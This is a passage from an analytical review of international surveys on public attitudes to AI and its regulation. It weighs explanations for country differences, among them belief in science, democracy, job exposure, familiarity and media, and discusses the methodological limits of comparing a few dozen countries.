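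But the wording makes these questions easy to agree with. All are agree-disagree items, none mentions a drawback, and few people would object to a "guaranteed" way of stopping a dangerous machine. The institute didn't specify how the switch would work, and respondents could imagine the company, the government or the user controlling it. Another item combines two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, so a person who accepts only one can't answer accurately.

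The institute calls its research independent, but it presents the results as an argument for binding oversight, beginning with the report's title. Its several forced-choice questions are a better test. When voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. Support for oversight was lower in other choices. For example, 65% of all voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review. The bipartisan majority therefore doesn't depend on the agree-disagree format, although 86% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would accept real restrictions on AI.

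Republicans also favored some kinds of control more than Democrats did. They were more likely to support restricting exports of AI to adversaries (72% versus 61%) and having the government test models for threats to national security (65% versus 56%). Democrats were more likely to support having the government, rather than companies, lead on safety standards (67% versus 61%).

The sample is another weakness. The institute found that 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited. Annenberg's survey that summer found the opposite pattern, with 47% of people under 30 expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Pew's 2026 survey found only a small age gap. Differences between the questions may explain some of this, but opt-in panels may also attract unusually positive young people. The institute's age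 results are therefore less reliable than its finding that the parties agree, unless the panels misrepresent one party's voters more than the other's.

### Ideology in the United States and Europe

Ideology may matter differently outside the United States. The polling company Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven European countries about AI. Social Europe describes the results as a geographical divide rather than an ideological one. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Among progressive voters in the United States and Britain, up to 57% considered AI harmful. In comparable groups in Hungary, Poland and Spain, positive and neutral answers were more common.

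These results show that left-wing hostility to AI is not universal. They don't show that ideology matters much less than geography, because that would require comparing progressives with other voters in each country. Suppose that 57% of American progressives considered AI harmful and that progressives made up 40% of the Americans surveyed. For the national figure to be 50%, about 45% of other Americans must have considered AI harmful. The gap between progressives and other Americans would then be 12 points, only slightly smaller than the 15-point gap between the United States and continental Europe.

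Social Europe suggests that Europeans are less hostile to AI because they have not yet experienced as many of its costs. In the United States, 63% said that a data centre next door would be bad news, roughly two to three times the share in the European countries. The article is an opinion piece urging European progressives not to adopt Anglo-American hostility to AI, so emphasising geography serves its argument. Local costs are a plausible explanation, but they would account for Britons being nearly as negative as Americans only if Britons face similar costs.

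### What "left" and "right" mean in different countries

Whether people on the left or the right trust a regulator more depends on the regulator. In Europe, people who view right-wing populist parties favourably have less trust in the European Union to regulate AI than other people do. The table shows the gaps that Poushter and colleagues found in 2025.

| Party | Trust in the EU among people favourable to the party | Trust in the EU among people unfavourable to it |
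|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 43% | 78% |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32% | 51% |
| Reform UK | 46% | 63% |
| Vox (Spain) | 50% | 65% |
| Greek Solution | 27% | 42% |
| National Rally (France) | 38% | 52% |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% |

These parties' supporters generally trust the United States to regulate AI more than their compatriots do, so their low trust in the EU is not a general dislike of regulators. It may have more to do with their view of the EU than with AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people's overall opinion of the EU strongly predicted whether they trusted it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view.

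Nationality also matters. Dutch people who like the Party for Freedom trust the EU on AI more than French people who dislike National Rally do. Supporters of Fidesz and Alternative for Germany both count as right-wing populists, but Fidesz governed Hungary at the time of the survey while Alternative for Germany was in opposition, so only Fidesz supporters had their own party in charge of national AI rules.

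People on the political right are usually more likely than those on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In Australia, 53% of people on the right and 15% of those on the left trusted it to do so. In Spain, the figures were 45% and 21%. Turkey was the exception, with 16% on the right and 30% on the left.

Pew classified Americans as liberal, moderate or conservative, while people elsewhere placed themselves on a scale from left to right. Rice and Wu doubt that "ideology" has a clear meaning across countries with different political systems, religions and media. A Turkish conservative and an Australian conservative may both call themselves right-wing but have opposite views of an American AI regulator.

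## Tests of competing explanations for the country differences

Survey artefacts and models of the self explain some of the country differences in attitudes to AI. Researchers have also pointed to belief in science, economic hopes, trust in government, democracy, fear for jobs, familiarity with AI and media coverage. An explanation is more convincing if it holds both among individuals and across countries, but most of these hold clearly at only one of those levels. Nearly all the evidence is about optimism rather than control.

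### Belief in science and technology

People who think science improves the world should tend to think AI does too, and if this link is general, it should appear across countries. Flanders and Nungsari tested it with the World Values Survey, in which 57% of people who took a side said AI is good for humanity. They trained a computer program to predict each person's answer from 287 other items, on subjects ranging from religion to bribery.

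Flanders and Nungsari scored the program by the chance that it rates a random person who called AI good above a random person who called it bad. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1, and the program scored 0.769. By far the most useful item was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. They also trained ten programs separately for each of the 24 countries. In 20 countries, this item was among the ten most useful in at least half of the programs. No other item reached that level in more than five countries.

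Without the science item, the score fell only to 0.747, because other answers contain much of the same information. People were also more likely to call AI good if they had been to university, used email, welcomed immigration or were happy to leave decisions to experts. The last may be related to delegation, though the survey had no question about leaving decisions to AI. The rankings below the science item are unstable. Two programs trained on different people from the same country typically shared only about four of their ten most useful items.

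The two questions, numbers 118 and 121 in the questionnaire, are also very similar. Both ask broadly whether something is good or bad for the world, so someone who tends to be gloomy about everything would answer both negatively. Flanders and Nungsari correctly point out that AI raises worries of its own, such as surveillance and machines that act by themselves, but this doesn't show how much of the link comes from the similarity of the questions.

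### Value profiles

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the respondents into 11 profiles of people with similar values and social positions. They left the answers about AI out of the sorting. Including those answers would have made some profiles enthusiastic or hostile by construction.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Called AI good, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Secular and individualist, with little confidence in institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% |
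| Religious, traditional and active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Religious mainstream, well connected to institutions | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Religious and morally strict, with few resources | 18.4% | 60.3% |
| In favour of coercive order but tolerant of some rule-breaking | 5.1% | 59.0% |
| Trusting of institutions and active in civic groups | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Moderately secular and open to outsiders | 8.8% | 55.2% |
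| Very secular, liberal and cosmopolitan | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Disadvantaged and politically inactive | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| Hostile to outsiders | 4.9% | 51.1% |
| Religious and traditional about family life | 8.8% | 49.1% |

Religious profiles appear both near the top and at the very bottom of the table, and secular profiles are just as scattered, so being religious or secular is a poor guide to a person's view of AI. Together, the 11 profiles account for only 0.7% of the variation among individuals. Even in the most favourable profile, 38% of those who took a side called AI bad for humanity.

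People's specific beliefs matter more to their view of AI than their overall profile does. A belief in science one standard deviation stronger was associated with a 16.6 percentage point higher chance of calling AI good among very secular, liberal people, and a 4.7 point higher chance among religious people active in associations.

The profiles are somewhat arbitrary. When Flanders and Nungsari repeated the sorting with 1,000 people from each country, many respondents ended up in different groups. The new profiles still explained only about 1% of the variation, so the weak connection between general values and views of AI doesn't depend on where the boundaries between profiles are.

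### Three groups of countries

Flanders and Nungsari then grouped the countries by their mix of profiles and average values, again without using the answers about AI. The first two columns of figures in the table come from their results, and the last two are rough calculations that include people who had not heard of AI.

| Group | Called AI good, of those who took a side | Had not heard of AI | Called AI good, including those who had not heard | Called AI bad, including those who had not heard |
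|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 13% | 50% | 37% |
| Secular: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 6% | 57% | 37% |

Belief in science is weak in the religious-traditional group, but that group has the most favourable view of AI. Within its four countries, people who believed more in science were no more likely to call AI good. People whose belief in science was one standard deviation stronger were 8 points more likely to call AI good in the mixed group and 14 points more likely in the secular group.

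Flanders and Nungsari trained the program on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out. It scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which is little better than guessing. People in these countries are favourable to AI for different reasons than people elsewhere.

Some of the religious-traditional group's lead in the share calling AI good comes from leaving out people who had never heard of AI. They average about 23% in three of the group's countries, and the data for the fourth, Morocco, contain no such answers. When people who had never heard of AI are included, the group no longer has the largest share calling AI good, but it still has the smallest share calling it bad. Similarly, countries in Pew's survey differed more in concern than in excitement. In seven of the 24 countries, at least 10% of people said they didn't know or gave no answer.

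A single country can also shift the group's average. If one of the four is 20 points more favourable than the other three, it raises the average by 5 points.

### Economic gains and dissatisfaction

People who have seen their country grow richer with new technology may expect AI to continue the trend. In its 2025 Monitor, Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, also tended to be the most likely to expect it to help their economies. According to Stanford HAI, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% on average across countries.

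However, expecting AI to help the economy is itself a form of optimism about AI, so the two answers would go together even if economic hopes explained nothing. A better test would use a measure that doesn't rely on respondents' answers, such as each country's wage growth. The United States is hard to explain this way, because it has many of the leading AI companies but its public is among the least excited in the world. Americans may expect the profits to go to a few firms. If so, excitement depends on how people think the gains will be shared as well as on how large they will be.

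AI might also appeal to people who want to change the status quo. If so, people who are worse off should view AI more favourably than their compatriots do, but in the World Values Survey the opposite is more common. Flanders and Nungsari combined 12 items on education, economic position, occupation and location into a measure of advantage, and in several profiles the more advantaged people were more likely to call AI good. In the disadvantaged and politically inactive profile, 53.1% called AI good, which was below average.

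The evidence on dissatisfaction with institutions is mixed. The profile most favourable to AI has little confidence in institutions, which is consistent with people welcoming AI as a replacement for officials they distrust. Within that profile, however, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI.

### Trust in government to regulate AI

People who trust their government to prevent harm from AI may worry less about it. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, and the United States was lowest at 31%. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found a wider range, from 89% in India to 22% in Greece.

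Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. The American figure is 13 points higher than the one from Ipsos, so the wording or the sample makes a considerable difference. Combs (2025), in *AI anxiety*, notes that people in Pew's survey generally trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the European Union, the United States or China to do so.

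India, with high trust and low concern, and the United States, with low trust and high concern, both fit the explanation. But Greeks were about as concerned as Americans, though only half as likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In India, Kenya, Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa, Pew found no significant link between individuals' excitement about AI and their trust in their country to regulate it. All five countries have below-average concern about AI, so the explanation works least well for individuals in some of the countries whose low concern it is meant to explain.

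*Beyond the machine*, a survey of more than 3,000 people in Japan and Britain, found that respondents who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general were also more likely to trust AI. People may extend their confidence in institutions to the technology those institutions oversee. Or some people may simply be more trusting, in which case a better regulator would not necessarily make anyone more optimistic about AI.

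Americans' low trust in regulators may be part of a broader distrust of organisations. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures net trust, which is the share of Americans who trust a person or organisation to use AI responsibly minus the share who distrust them. Net trust was +16 for the respondents themselves and +7 for their family members, but −14 for AI companies and −22 for news organisations.

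### Democracy

People in less democratic countries tend to view AI more favourably. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined the Melbourne study's results for 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index. They suggest that people who are used to decisions they can't question may object less to an AI whose decisions nobody can explain. People may also defer to authority or defend the institutions they live under, and extend the same tolerance to machines.

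Each figure in the table is the change in a country's average answer that goes with one more point on the democracy index.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Acceptance of AI | Perceived trustworthiness of AI | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Age, gender, education and national income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | −0.068 | −0.051 |
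| All of these | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 |

Before any adjustment, a country five points more democratic than another scores about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point trust scale. After all the adjustments, the difference shrinks to about 0.2 points and is no longer statistically significant, but the results for acceptance and trustworthiness remain significant. Kiss and Rosa-García also found that accounting for democracy reduced the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%.

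The results were similar without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which are among the least democratic countries in the data. They were also similar with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, which makes it unlikely that AI caused the pattern by weakening democracy.

The data are a bigger problem because many of the countries where online panels represent the public least well are also less democratic. Part of the gap attributed to democracy may therefore come from unrepresentative samples. Stanford HAI notes that the study's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

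The survey also included no questions about tolerance of unexplained decisions, so the proposed mechanism remains untested. *WEIRD institutions and consumers perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* reports that democracy, education, income and being Western are each associated with less positive views of AI. Most countries that rank high on one of these also rank high on the others.

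### Exposure to job loss

Rich countries have more office workers, whose tasks a language model can often do, so their people may have more reason to fear AI. Expectations about jobs partly fit this explanation. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in Nigeria, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected it to eliminate jobs. Japan and South Korea don't fit the explanation, because they are also rich and have many office workers.

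If exposure to job loss were the main reason for worry, people in exposed jobs would also be more negative about AI than others in their country. Yet in the World Values Survey's secular group, which includes most rich countries, people with more education and better jobs were more likely to call AI good. They may expect AI to make their work easier, or feel confident that they could find other work. Few people anywhere fear for their own jobs. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their job within five years, and 56% thought it unlikely.

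Changes over time also don't fit well with the idea that job fears determine general concern about AI. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 45 to 59 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 75% to 84% in a year. In Pew's surveys over roughly the same period, concern about AI fell among 50- to 64-year-olds, though the two age groups overlap only partly. Among Americans under 30, both job fears and general concern rose.

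Fear of AI in particular occupations doesn't follow wealth. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries, who gave their views on AI replacing doctors, judges, managers, caregivers, religious leaders and journalists. Fear was high in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and low in Japan, China and Turkey. People were afraid when they thought AI lacked the abilities an occupation requires.

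These answers have more to do with delegating decisions to AI than with job loss. An Indian farmer who doesn't want to appear before an AI judge, for example, isn't worried about human judges losing their jobs.

Generation Z's concern about the dangers of AI doesn't follow the usual ranking of countries either. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), it was 40% in India and the United States, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, and below 20% in parts of Europe and Asia.

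### Familiarity and use

People often become less afraid of a technology once they have used it. If this explains the country differences, countries where people are more familiar with AI should be more optimistic about it. This holds in some surveys but not in others.

In the Google survey, 39% of Indians said they knew a lot about AI tools, compared with 8% of Americans and 4% of Japanese people (Ipsos, 2026). Across the 13 countries in the earlier table from that survey, the share of people who said they knew a lot and the share who leaned towards excitement have a correlation of about 0.7.

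In Pew's survey, by contrast, far more Japanese people than Indians had heard a lot about AI. Hearing about AI differs from knowing about it, and modest people may understate their knowledge, but much of the reversal must come from who joins an Indian survey panel. Awareness and concern both tend to be higher in the richer countries Pew surveyed, so familiarity seems to produce worry in Pew's survey and optimism in the other.

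Data on actual use support Pew's findings. Stanford HAI notes that emerging economies report high workplace use in online surveys, but in data on whole populations, people in richer countries use AI more. If using AI made countries optimistic about it, richer countries would be more optimistic.

Trust also did not rise along with use between the Melbourne study's two rounds. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India, more than in any other country, although more than 80% of Indian employees in the Melbourne study used AI regularly.

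Familiarity remains a reasonable explanation for differences among individuals. But GovAI's research review, *What does the public think about AI*, notes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about certain risks. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot invent a legal case may use it every day and still want a person to check its work.

### News coverage and fiction

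News reports and films may shape how people imagine AI, especially if they have little experience of it. English-speaking countries share many of these reports and films, which could be why people in several of them are so negative about AI. *Beyond the machine* reports that fear of AI reduced trust in it more in Britain than in Japan, and connects this to a British debate that is more contentious and focused on risks. But Britain and Japan differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that the debate is responsible.

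If gloomy news coverage made people negative about AI, those who follow the news most should be the most negative. In the World Values Survey's secular group of countries, which includes the United States and Canada, people who used more sources of information were more likely to call AI good. This is only a rough test, because Flanders and Nungsari counted email, mobile phones and conversations as sources along with the news. Journalists also write for their audience, so public worry may cause gloomy coverage as well as result from it.

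The role of fiction is even less certain. An experimenter could randomly assign people to watch a film with a friendly robot or one with a murderous robot, then ask everyone about AI. But that would measure the effect of a single film, while the claim about Japan is that growing up with Astro Boy shaped people's attitudes.

### Models that combine individuals and countries

Multilevel models estimate the influence of individual and national characteristics at the same time. In a simple version, the answer of person *i* in country *c* is:

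answer = overall average + b × (individual traits of *i*) + g × (national traits of *c*) + unexplained country difference + unexplained individual difference

For example, the coefficient *b* measures how much more positive graduates are than other people in the same country, and *g* measures how much more positive people are in richer countries. Separating the two helps researchers avoid the ecological fallacy.

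*Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (Wang, 2025) found that both individual and national factors matter for how people see AI, according to Flanders and Nungsari. Rice and Wu analysed 20 economies, where the share of people who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43.4% to 84.5%. The influences they examined included support for science and trust in institutions.

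Jungherr and colleagues expected people in all nine of their countries to reason similarly about military AI, because people who know little about a new weapon fall back on their general views of AI and of military force. Their results only partly supported this expectation. The World Values Survey gives more reason to doubt it, since belief in science was associated with a favourable view of AI in most places but not in the religious-traditional group.

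### What a few dozen countries can show

The World Values Survey has 40,960 respondents, but for testing explanations based on national characteristics, its sample size is 24, the number of countries. Interviewing another thousand Swedes would improve the estimate of Swedish opinion but add no new information about whether democracies are warier of AI.

A correlation has to exceed about 0.40 across 24 countries, or about 0.29 across 47, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher who tests ten unrelated national characteristics has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result by chance alone.

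Overlap between the explanations makes matters worse. Rich countries tend to be older, more democratic, more secular and more individualist, so a model has to separate democracy from the others using the few countries where they diverge, such as rich but undemocratic Gulf states. As a rule of thumb:

equivalent number of countries = actual number × (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in democracy that age, gender, education and income account for. The margins of error that Kiss and Rosa-García report imply that this share is roughly three quarters. Their 47 countries therefore provide about as much information on the separate effect of democracy as 12 countries would if democracy were unrelated to those characteristics.

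Adjusting for more characteristics can make an estimate worse. If democracy makes people better educated and education makes them warier of AI, then adjusting for education removes part of democracy's real effect. If the researcher leaves education out, the estimate for democracy may include an effect of education that democracy didn't cause. Correlations across countries can't distinguish between these cases, but they can rule out some explanations. For example, wealth alone can't explain why South Koreans are so much less concerned about AI than Americans.

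### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Panel data, which follow the same people over time, would remove many of these problems. A researcher could see whether a person becomes more or less worried after she starts using AI or loses her job to it. Her upbringing and her country's history stay the same between interviews, so they can't explain the change. Another event, such as a scandal in the news, could happen at the same time, but it would also affect her colleagues who didn't start using AI.

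Repeated surveys of the same countries are a weaker version of this method because each round has different respondents, but they can still rule out some explanations. Japan's religious traditions did not change between the Melbourne study's two rounds, so they can't explain why Japanese willingness to rely on AI fell so sharply, although they may still affect its overall level.

Natural experiments use events that change one factor and leave others mostly unchanged. In spring 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks because of an order from the country's data protection authority. Surveys in Italy and neighbouring countries before and after the interruption could have tested whether losing the tool changed people's views. A change of government is more useful for testing trust, because it quickly raises trust among the winning side's supporters and lowers it among the losing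 side's, without changing the technology. If trust in regulators affects optimism, the winning side's supporters should also become more optimistic about AI.

Comparisons within a country would help test the media explanation. French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians have the same federal government and closely linked economies but mostly watch and read different news. If English-language media make people wary of AI, English speakers should be more negative about it than French speakers of the same age, education and occupation. A survey could also ask both groups whether a person should approve an AI's decisions, to test whether the media affect the wish for control as well as optimism.
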